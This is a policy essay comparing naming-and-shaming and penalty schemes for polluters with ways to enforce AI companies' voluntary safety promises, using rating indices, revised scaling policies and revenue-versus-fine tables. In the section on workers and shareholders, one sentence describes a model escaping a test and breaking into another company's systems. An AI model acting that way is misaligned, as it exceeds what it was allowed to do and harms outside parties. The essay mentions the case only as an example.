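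Joining the scheme cut pollution concentrations at plants with poor records by about 32 percent on one measure and 33 percent on the other. Roughly half of the cut came within a month or so and the rest after six months. Plants with good records did not respond immediately, and their later response disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

A plant can lower the concentration of its discharges by adding water, but water flows rose by no more than about 10 percent in the available data. At 44 plants with poor records, the scheme cut actual discharges by an estimated 6.2 tonnes a day on the first measure and 11.6 on the second. A bigger worry is the comparison group, because the agency chose plants for the scheme that polluted heavily, not at random. García López and colleagues found no systematic difference between rated and unrated plants, but García, Afsah and Sterner acknowledge in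 *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* that others have argued something besides PROPER may have caused the cuts.

Companies also supplied more than a third of the readings themselves. On the first measure, these readings were 13 percent lower than official ones at plants with poor records and 24 percent lower at plants with good records. Allowing for these differences hardly changed the scheme's estimated effect, but they suggest that ratings based on AI companies' own reports could be misleading, because companies with the best reputations may understate their problems just as much as the others.

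PROPER had no penalties of its own, so any pressure came from the publicity, though not necessarily through shame alone. Managers said in a survey that the agency's one-page checklist had shown them faults they hadn't known about. Plants rated Red or Black were breaking the law, and a private letter from the regulator may have made them expect an inspection. Nabiel Makarim, the BAPEDAL official who conceived the scheme, relied on embarrassment because he thought losing face mattered a great deal in Indonesia and bad publicity would move companies far more than good publicity.

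García and colleagues later found that foreign-owned plants responded more than private Indonesian ones, and that plants in densely populated areas had more reason to clean up. Foreign owners may have had reputations to protect elsewhere, and plants in densely populated areas have more neighbours who could complain.

The scheme stopped in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. By June of that year, 92 of the 168 plants had failing colour ratings, up from 80 a year earlier. Companies short of money probably had more urgent concerns than their ratings. The government later revived the scheme.

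### A campaign group's ratings in India

In India, a non-governmental organisation, the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, graded the country's largest pulp and paper mills through its Green Rating Project and published the results. *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (Powers, Blackman and colleagues, 2011) used survey data from the mills and found that, as in Indonesia, pollution fell significantly at dirty mills but not at cleaner ones. Mills in wealthier areas responded more, as did companies that owned only one mill.

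This evidence is weaker than Indonesia's because it mainly compares mills that started out dirty with mills that started out clean. After an unusually bad year, a mill tends to look better the next time, whether or not anyone has rated it. Still, the result suggests that a list can have some effect even if no official compiles it. This matters for AI because private groups publish nearly all ratings of AI companies.

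A private rater usually needs companies' cooperation to get good data. The Indian state of Maharashtra avoided this problem in June 2017 by introducing compulsory star ratings for industrial plants. According to EPIC India's *Information Disclosure to Improve Environmental Regulation*, the state bases the stars on inspectors' own tests, which it can also use in legal action against a plant.

### Public and private complaints in China

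The best evidence that publicity itself matters comes from an experiment across China, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024). Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned polluting companies to different groups. When a company in one group broke a pollution limit, citizens complained to the regulator publicly on the social network Weibo. For another group, citizens complained privately, and for a control group they did nothing.

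Public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent, according to Buntaine and colleagues' 2022 draft. Private complaints gave the regulator much the same information but had a smaller effect. The researchers also varied the share of companies treated across areas, and found no sign that control companies polluted more while regulators were busy with the treated ones.

The government was the audience that mattered here. When the researchers gave some of the posts extra likes and shares, regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply in writing and 65 percent more likely to investigate on site, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints made regulators think less about economic growth and more about avoiding unrest over pollution.

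China's regulators already had readings that showed a violation, and they had the power to punish it. Publicity gave them a reason to do so. A similar campaign could help where an AI regulator has proof of a breach but is reluctant to upset the company, though it would do little where nobody knows whether the company broke its promise.

### Brazil's list of high-deforestation municipalities

In January 2008 Brazil's environment ministry published a list of 36 municipalities in the Amazon with especially bad deforestation records. It used satellite data to choose them by the total area cleared, the area cleared in the previous three years and whether clearing was increasing. A municipality could get off the list by entering 80 percent of its eligible private land in an environmental register and bringing yearly deforestation below 40 square kilometres.

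Listing did more than shame municipalities. Federal inspectors concentrated on them, and farmers there faced extra paperwork before they could legally clear land. From mid-2008, farmers throughout the Amazon had to show they complied with environmental rules before they could get subsidised rural credit. Because that rule applied whether or not a municipality was listed, it can't by itself explain a difference between the two groups, though it may have affected them unequally.

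In *Naming and Shaming for Conservation*, Cisneros, Zhou and Börner (2015) compared listed municipalities with similar unlisted ones from 2002 to 2012. Listing considerably reduced deforestation, and an effect remained after they accounted for inspections, land registration and credit. In *Getting Greener by Going Black*, Assunção and Rocha (2019) also found that deforestation fell, but they attributed this to closer monitoring and enforcement.

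Shame may account for the effect that Cisneros and colleagues could not explain by other measures. Mayors disliked the label, and buyers could avoid a whole municipality. But a farmer who knows that inspectors are watching the area may leave the forest alone without ever meeting one, and a count of inspections or fines would miss that deterrent effect. The Brazilian evidence therefore supports publishing a list and sending inspectors to the places on it, but it provides much weaker support for publishing a list alone.

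### Workers and shareholders

Two studies from richer countries show more clearly which audiences react. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with serious safety violations, generally when the penalty exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are much alike except for the press release, and Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this to estimate the publicity's effects.

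After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry complied much better and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their workers, who could learn from the local news what conditions to object to.

This evidence is very encouraging for a regulator with few inspectors. But OSHA issued the press release after its inspectors had visited the workplace, found the violation and set a penalty, so the publicity extended the effect of enforcement that had required experts and legal power.

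In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured how far companies' share prices fell when penalties from British financial regulators became public. The regulators kept their investigations quiet until then, so the fall was unlikely to reflect earlier news. The loss of reputation, meaning the fall in value beyond the direct cost of the penalty, was nearly nine times the size of the fine on average.

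That loss occurred only when the misconduct had harmed the company's own customers or investors. Shareholders hardly reacted when it had harmed third parties. This makes commercial sense, because customers will leave a bank if they find out it cheats its clients, but may see no reason to leave if it was careless about money laundering.

Many of the worst harms from AI would fall on third parties, who need not be customers of the lab that built the model. A model could escape from a test and break into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, or help someone design a biological weapon. If investors in AI companies behave like those in the British study, a lab named for endangering third parties will lose little, while one named for leaking its customers' data could lose a great deal. Publishing names would then be least effective at enforcing the most important promises, which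 are those that protect third parties.

The comparison with AI labs is limited because the British companies were in finance and none of them had caused anything like a disaster. Investors would care about harm to outsiders if they expected it to bring lawsuits, new regulation or a ban. Customers might also reason that a lab whose model harmed outsiders could not protect them either. A government can give investors more reason to care by attaching a legal consequence to being listed, so that a breach that endangers outsiders also costs the company money.

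### Why the results differ

Naming companies had the most effect on those that had done the least to reduce pollution. The dirty plants in Indonesia and India could often cut pollution cheaply, by running equipment they already owned or changing a simple process, while further cuts at a clean plant would have needed new investment. Naming might likewise work on AI companies that have published no safety framework, but it is less likely to work on the leading labs, which have already taken the easy steps.

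The audience must also be able to act on the information. The grades on clinic walls in Kenya made no measurable difference, perhaps because patients chose a clinic for other reasons. WHO's alert about contaminated cough syrups could work differently because it named specific products that any health ministry could take off the shelves. A table of safety grades for AI companies gives a hospital or a bank much less to act on unless it also lists which products to avoid and why.

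All of the successful schemes relied on fairly solid measurements, such as water samples, satellite images or inspectors' reports, and most also had a regulator with legal powers in the background. Ratings of AI companies usually have neither the measurements nor the regulator.

### Transparency scores for AI companies

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have rated AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models, from the training data to the number of users. Their index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets. It doesn't measure safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reports an average score of 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

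The researchers changed their method between the first two editions, so the results don't necessarily show that naming worked for a year and then stopped working. In 2023 they scored what they could find in public. In 2024 they used the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and this request led companies to make new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Some of the new information simply clarified existing practice, such as that a company used no human labour to create its training data.

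The 2025 edition is harder to compare with earlier ones. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers rewrote the other 36. They also made some indicators stricter. A company used to earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also scored a different set of companies, including newcomers xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last with 14 points.

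Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The average for companies scored in both years fell by 11 points in 2025, compared with 17 for the index as a whole, so more than a third of the index's fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Stricter indicators explain an unknown part of the rest, and some of it came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved while Amazon's hardly moved under the same new rules, which suggests that Meta also became less open.

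Companies can also refuse to take part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 but only seven did in 2025, although the researchers had asked more companies. The researchers used public documents to score six of the others, including Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple declined and received no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. If companies that refuse get no score, those that expect a low one have a reason to refuse.

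The index prompted some useful disclosures. In 2025, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect their model weights from theft, compared with 5 of 16 in Wang and colleagues' earlier check. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the change to companies that made new disclosures for the index. The two checks covered different groups of companies, and nobody tested whether the weights had become harder to steal. During the 2025 scoring, companies corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A company can revise its answers in a few weeks without changing how it builds or tests its models.

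IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it cares about openness, and hardly at all on industry-wide pressures. If customers or investors were punishing secrecy, the scores would probably be closer together.

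### Safety grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more directly with the promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collects evidence on each company and gives it to a panel of outside experts. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

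| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The first column is only a rough guide, because the institute has since changed many of its indicators. The last two columns are easier to compare, since 35 of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition came from the previous one and the panel was almost the same. Small changes in grade still mean little. For example, the institute lists OpenAI's average of 2.28 as a C in its main table and as a C+ in its text.

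Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes were partly due to disclosure. Meta answered the institute's survey, which it had not done for the December edition, and published a more detailed safety framework. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey is one of the indicators and also gives the panel more evidence. But xAI's record had worsened too. The reviewers cited reports of sexual images of children made with Grok, and one of the two new indicators covers such incidents. The published grades don't show how much each factor counted.

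The most important change in conduct was for the worse. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to pause on their own if a model came too close to a dangerous threshold. By July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped that promise, and some made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

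All four companies retreated from their promises despite having received public grades since 2024. They might have retreated sooner or further without the index, but we can't tell because there is no comparison group of ungraded labs. Retreating had little effect on their grades, though. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, and Meta's grade rose. Averaging makes this likely, because a company that falls from a B to a C in one of six areas loses only about 0.17 points overall, roughly half the distance between adjacent grades such as C and C+. A company can abandon its strongest promise and make up the loss by publishing more in other areas.

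The three leading companies all got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for "existential safety", which covers plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None scored above a D+ there. Companies had also received only Ds and Fs in this area in December, according to Fortune (2025). Publishing a document is much easier than solving a research problem or delaying a model, so a company under mild pressure would improve its information sharing first.

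The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are true and that, like Wang and colleagues, it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just hasn't disclosed what it does. It doesn't grade the protection of model weights, because companies reveal too little about it. A company can also question the institute's neutrality, because one indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

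A government without engineers probably shouldn't produce grades like these, but it could publish simpler facts, starting with the White House accord. On 1 January 2027 an official could list whether each of the six companies had hired an outside auditor, and a newspaper could check every entry. Companies should get private notice first, as in Indonesia, because some will comply before publication and because a correction rarely gets as much attention as the original mistake. The list should name companies that don't reply, so that they can't protect themselves by staying silent. The official should ask the same questions every year and list each broken promise separately, so that good marks for something else can't offset it.

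## How penalties change what companies are willing to promise

When a government starts to penalise companies for breaking safety promises, it gives them a reason to promise less. A company that never made a promise can't be fined, banned from government purchasing or put on an official's list for breaking one.

Refusing to sign is the most visible way for a company to limit its exposure to penalties, but there are others. A company can promise to test for one danger instead of five. It can replace "we will test every model before release" with "we will test models appropriately", so that an official without technical expertise can no longer tell whether it has kept its word. It can also reserve the right to revise the promise, then revise it just before a breach.

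### The decision to sign

In the earlier example, a company gains $100 million by skipping safety tests. Suppose signing a promise to run them brings the company $30 million in goodwill from customers and officials. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, the company signs, skips the tests and keeps the $30 million.

If a breach carries an expected penalty of $120 million, breaking the promise no longer pays. But signing and running the tests would leave the company $70 million worse off than not signing, so it doesn't sign. Even an expected penalty of $50 million, though too small to make a signatory run the tests, would deter the company from signing because it exceeds the $30 million that signing is worth.

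In both cases, the penalty has led companies that planned to break the promise to drop out, so a buyer can put more trust in the remaining signatories, but it hasn't produced any extra tests. To get more testing, the government also has to make staying out expensive.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled how the threat of a law can lead a company to sign a voluntary agreement. Suppose an AI company would lose $70 million by signing and running the tests, but refusing would carry a 40 percent chance of a law that would cost it $250 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company does better by signing.

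| | No penalty for breach | Expected penalty of $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a law | Signs and skips the tests (gains $30 million) | Stays out (gains and loses nothing) |
| 40 percent chance of a $250 million law if it stays out | Signs and skips the tests (gains $30 million) | Signs and runs the tests (loses $70 million instead of $100 million) |

The company signs to avoid the threatened law and keeps its promise to avoid the penalty. The more likely the law is, the more demanding a promise the company will accept. If the law has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company will accept a promise that costs up to $130 million to keep, which is the $100 million it expects to lose by refusing plus the $30 million in goodwill. If the chance is 10 percent, the limit falls to $55 million. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a stronger threat generally leads to an agreement with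 larger cuts in pollution. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), they warned that an agreement can also leave the environment worse off, depending partly on who has more bargaining power.

A low-capacity state has trouble making this threat, because a company fears a law only as much as it expects the state to enforce it. If the company could ignore the $250 million law at an expected cost of $50 million, it would pay at most $20 million to avoid a 40 percent chance of that law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements in Developing Countries* (Blackman, Uribe and colleagues, 2012) gives this as a reason to doubt that voluntary schemes can make up for weak regulation.

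When several companies face the same threat of legislation, some may leave the testing to others. Suppose six companies like the one in the example know that legislators will act only if fewer than four of them sign. If exactly four sign, each has a reason to stay, because legislators would act if it left. The other two avoid the law without running any tests. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that a group of firms can still have a reason to take part when others free-ride.

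Companies can also weaken the threat of a law before any negotiation starts. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant 2010) models a firm that first cleans up a little on its own. The regulator then has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one passed, so the firm can hold out for a weaker agreement. If early steps by the company in the example cut the chance of a law from 40 to 20 percent, the most expensive promise it would accept falls from $130 million to $80 million. In the model, society loses from the early clean-up when an agreement follows, but gains when the regulator can only legislate. A lab that publishes a safety framework before anyone asks for one may be sincere, but the framework may still make a law less likely and allow the lab to hold out for a weaker agreement.

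### Chemical companies that promised to improve

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a large scheme with almost no penalties. Every member had to adopt its codes. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry had several disasters in that decade, the worst of which was the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

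The codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company required to reduce its waste could choose by how much, and might comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

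King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared factories of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that were large, well known, or more polluting than their peers were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

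Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half in this period, so a trade association could have truthfully reported great progress under its scheme. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the scheme probably didn't cause the drop. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The possibility of expulsion may discourage polluting firms from joining trade association schemes for self-regulation. Such firms have a good reason to join, since after an accident they can point to their membership as evidence that they took care. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four schemes and more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one scheme tended to attract firms that polluted more, while another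 tended to attract cleaner firms. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Lenox offers expulsion only as a likely explanation, and four schemes are too few to rule out others.

Nuclear power companies in the United States had a stronger arrangement, in which their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could pass its findings to the federal nuclear regulator. King and Lenox report that it did so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. This arrangement would suit a government without AI engineers, because the industry provides the expertise and the state imposes the penalty. But the industry body has to be willing to report its own members.

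### Voluntary schemes in Mexico and Colombia

Mexico's Clean Industry programme offered factories a certificate if they paid for an environmental audit and fixed the problems it found. The regulator agreed not to penalise factories for those problems while they were fixing them. *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries* (Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues, 2010) analysed the programme's first decade with data on more than 100,000 facilities. Factories that the regulator had recently fined were more likely to join. But after factories completed the programme, the regulator did not fine them at a substantially lower rate than factories that had never taken part.

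Penalties therefore seem to have brought dirty factories into the programme, as the theory predicts, without changing their conduct for long. The programme may still have been useful, since *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification* reports patterns consistent with certificates helping the Mexican regulator decide where to focus. If inspectors can leave certified factories alone, they have more time for the rest, although the fines data are a reason to keep checking the certified ones too.

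Colombian regulators signed 64 voluntary agreements with groups of firms and farms between 1995 and 2006. The environment ministry later examined 47 of them and found that only 10 had made significant progress on their environmental promises. Blackman and Uribe's team checked every commitment in four agreements with better reputations, which covered flower growers, palm oil producers, electricity companies and a regional business association.

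| Agreement | Commitments | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cut flowers | 33 | 61 percent |
| Palm oil | 37 | 43 percent |
| Electricity | 40 | 28 percent |
| East Antioquia businesses | 36 | 39 percent |
| All four | 146 | 42 percent |

The signatories clearly failed to keep 35 percent of the commitments and partly kept another 9 percent. For a further 14 percent, the wording was too vague or the monitoring too poor to tell. Many of the kept promises were procedural, such as holding workshops. The flower growers had promised to comply within one to two and a half years with pollution rules that already applied to them, but they took until 2003, more than six years after signing. Flower farms around Bogotá improved in the late 1990s without signing any agreement with their regulator, probably because foreign buyers were demanding cleaner production.

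The companies signed mostly because they wanted clear rules, some influence over those rules and time to comply. A 1993 law had created new environmental licences before anyone had written the procedures for issuing them. The regulators wanted to learn enough about each industry to regulate it. The agreements helped with this to some extent, leading to guides on environmental management and, for palm oil and electricity, written requirements for licence applications. Blackman and colleagues conclude that such agreements may be better for building a regulator's capacity than for reducing pollution.

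### What AI companies have signed, refused and revised

The EU's code of practice for AI developers came with a strong threat, because the AI Act applied to companies whether or not they signed the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and it objected to the copyright terms as overreach.

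The law's reach probably helps explain why so few other large Western developers refused to sign. xAI's partial signature was a reasonable result for the Commission, because xAI might have rejected the safety chapter along with the rest if the code had been a single document.

A different group stayed out of the White House accord of September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign. The accord has no penalty for breach, so they can't have been avoiding one. They may have been free-riding, since they benefit as much as the signatories if the accord keeps Congress from passing a law, but that is a guess. Meta had earlier turned down a code tied to heavy fines, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed this accord at a state dinner and then drafted it.

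Anthropic greatly narrowed a safety promise that it had written itself. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models' abilities. Later versions kept the same basic promise in different words. Under the third version, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and described many of its safety plans as public goals instead of firm commitments. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which are easier to check than a promise to pause.

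Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, especially those against theft by hostile states. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, and it promised to announce any such change.

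These reasons deserve some weight, because a pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in front. They also show that the cost of keeping a promise can grow after the company makes it. A delay that would have cost $100 million in 2023 might cost several times as much once rivals have caught up, and a penalty of $120 million would then no longer prevent a breach. But Anthropic faced no penalty for breaking its promise to pause, so fear of one can't explain the retreat. In the same week it kept another promise at great expense, refusing to give up its two restrictions on military use despite the Pentagon's threats.

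The law may already be changing how Anthropic divides its promises. In December 2025, just before California began to hold developers to their published frameworks, Anthropic issued a separate framework for complying with that law. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law required. California can probably enforce the compliance framework much more easily than the voluntary policy, although a false statement in either could still be deceptive.

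### How to discourage refusals and retreats

A government could let companies change their promises but penalise them for doing so without notice. For example, it could require a company to publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons 90 days before a change took effect, and to keep the old promise for any model already in training. An official without technical expertise could spot a violation by checking a saved copy of the framework. California requires less. A developer has up to 30 days after a major change to publish the new framework and its justification. By then, the company may already have released the model that gave it a reason to make the change.

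Advance notice would have given customers and legislators time to object to Anthropic's revision, but it would not have stopped the company, which announced the change and explained it at length. The notice period can't be very long, though, because a company that fears it won't be able to leave has another reason not to join.

A legal minimum that applies to every company reduces what a company gains by refusing to sign a promise. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $60 million, while the full promise costs $100 million. A company that refuses now pays $60 million, and one that signs pays a net $70 million after subtracting $30 million for goodwill. The advantage of refusing falls from $70 million to $10 million. A low-capacity state would have to build its minimum from duties whose breach it can establish from documents. If it can't enforce even those, the minimum costs a refusing company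 nothing and the advantage stays at $70 million.

Benefits reserved for signatories could close the remaining gap. The US Environmental Protection Agency rewarded members of its Performance Track programme with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and quicker reviews of water permits (Innes and Sam 2008). Lenox suggests preference in government purchasing as another reward. Losing such a benefit after a breach also works as a penalty.

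However, a benefit attracts companies that intend to break the promise as well as those that intend to keep it. Lenox would therefore offer rewards only where a scheme can detect and remove companies that don't comply. An AI regulator should be especially wary of offering less frequent reporting as a reward, because it would then have the least information about the companies it had decided to trust. Faster permits for data centres would be a safer reward.

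Fixed wording stops each company from writing its own escape clause, because the government, or a standards body it trusts, writes the text and companies can only accept or reject it. But fixed wording can still be vague. Colombia's four agreements shared most of their wording, including promises to "promote" environmental research and cleaner technology that officials had copied from one agreement to the next. A standard text should specify a document, a date or a number to be useful. It should also come in separate chapters, as the EU code does, and expire after a year or two so that somebody has to update it.

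### The case for leaving some promises unpunished

Penalties could also stop companies from making useful promises. When Anthropic published its first scaling policy, no law required one and nobody knew how to write one well. Competitors published their own versions within months. If a mistake in Anthropic's policy could have led to a large fine, the company's lawyers might have cut it to a page of generalities or advised against publishing it. Blackman and colleagues cite several studies that found stricter voluntary schemes attract fewer participants, and others that argue soft agreements are best when the main aim is to learn.

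Penalties could also make companies less candid. California's case against OpenAI relies on the company's own public descriptions of how it tested its models, so other labs may decide to disclose less about their testing. That would hinder a regulator with no engineers more than most.

The experience of Responsible Care only partly weakens this objection. If members improve no faster than non-members, a penalty does little harm by driving away companies that never meant to comply. But a detailed promise can be useful even if the company later breaks it, because it gives staff, journalists and courts something specific to hold the company to.

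A government can protect experiments by penalising different failures at different times. It could punish false statements and secret changes from the start, because an honest company can avoid both however uncertain the science is. For the first two years of a new kind of safety test, it could require a company that misses its own target only to say so publicly and explain why. After that, the target would become binding for companies that kept it in their frameworks. Some would delete it just before the deadline, but they would have to give 90 days' public notice.

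## What a frontier AI company stands to lose

The company in the earlier example gains $100 million by skipping its safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in more than that every day. A lab that skips a test mainly gains time, and the value of that time depends on how well the new model sells and what customers would have done while they waited.

### The value of a day and of six weeks

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's was running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

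These run rates project recent sales over twelve months, and no accounting standard defines them. Anthropic's looks sound, because its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026), and the company has grown quickly since. OpenAI's is less reliable. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave the figure as $50 billion, about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested.

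A lab that delays a new model can keep selling its old ones, so the delay mostly puts the new model's extra revenue at risk. OpenAI's recent shortfall gives a rough estimate of that revenue. OpenAI is earning about 20 percent less than its target, partly because customers disliked its latest model, GPT-6.2. The target was therefore about $62.5 billion, and a successful model might have added up to $12.5 billion a year, a quarter of current revenue. The estimates below assume that a new model would add a quarter to Anthropic's revenue too. This is probably high, since the model explains only part of OpenAI's shortfall.

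If customers wait for the new model, the company receives the money later and loses only the return it could have earned in the meantime. The table assumes a return of 10 percent a year and a model that sells for one year. If the model goes out of date on the same day regardless of when it is released, the company permanently loses six weeks of extra revenue. If some customers also move to a rival, it loses existing revenue.

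| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue, one day | $137 million | $222 million |
| All revenue, six weeks | $5.8 billion | $9.3 billion |
| New model's extra revenue, one day | $34 million | $55 million |
| Six-week delay, customers wait | $144 million | $233 million |
| Six-week delay, extra revenue lost for good | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| The same, and a tenth of existing revenue goes to rivals for a year | $6.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

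All of these figures are revenue, not profit. If running the models for customers costs half of the revenue, the gain from a breach is half as large.

At current annual revenue rates, the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of worldwide turnover comes to $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $2.4 billion for Anthropic. The AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, when both companies earned far less, so the maximum fine today would be lower. The next table compares OpenAI's gains with the maximum fines. For the two American states, it shows how many violations the state would have to prove for the fines to match those gains, even if it were certain to collect the maximum for each violation.

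| What the breach gains OpenAI | California | New York | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, $34 million | 35 violations | 13 violations | 2 percent |
| Six weeks, customers would have waited, $144 million | 144 | 49 | 10 percent |
| Six weeks of extra revenue, $1.4 billion | About 1,440 | About 480 | 96 percent |
| The same, plus customers kept from rivals, $6.4 billion | About 6,440 | About 2,150 | No chance is high enough |

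Even certain enforcement would not deter a single violation in either state. California's $1 million penalty equals about 42 minutes of the extra revenue from a new OpenAI model. The EU percentages are the same for Anthropic, because its gain and its maximum fine both rise with its revenue.

If OpenAI had a one-in-twenty chance of paying, as in the earlier example, the largest EU fine would have an expected cost of $75 million. That would deter it from releasing a model two days early if the extra revenue would otherwise be lost, or about three weeks early if customers would have waited. Some safety tests take less time than that, so the fine could discourage companies from skipping them, but it could hardly make a company hold back a model for months.

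### Larger losses than a fine

A company can lose much more than a fine. The table ranks the main possible losses roughly by size, although the order in the middle is a matter of judgement.

| Possible loss | Rough size | Speed | Who controls it | Observed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government's permission to offer a model | All of that model's revenue | Hours | In practice, mostly the United States or China | Anthropic, June 2026 |
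| Chips and cloud computing | Future models and most current sales | Days for cloud services, months for chips | A few suppliers, and governments that control exports | None over a safety promise |
| Investor confidence | Tens of billions of dollars | Minutes if listed, months if private | Shareholders and lenders | OpenAI's current funding round, amid slow sales |
| Enterprise customers | Billions a year | Weeks to a year | Thousands of separate companies | Some Anthropic customers, after the Pentagon's ban |
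| Skilled staff | Hard to price | Days | Employees | OpenAI, November 2023 |
| Access to a foreign market | From about $25 million a year to $15 billion | Days | That country or bloc | Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia |
| Government contracts | Hundreds of millions a year directly | Hours | The government that buys | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Insurance | Small at present | At renewal | Insurers | None |

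These cases show how large and sudden a loss can be. None was a penalty for breaking a voluntary safety commitment, so they don't show that anyone would impose such a loss for a broken promise.

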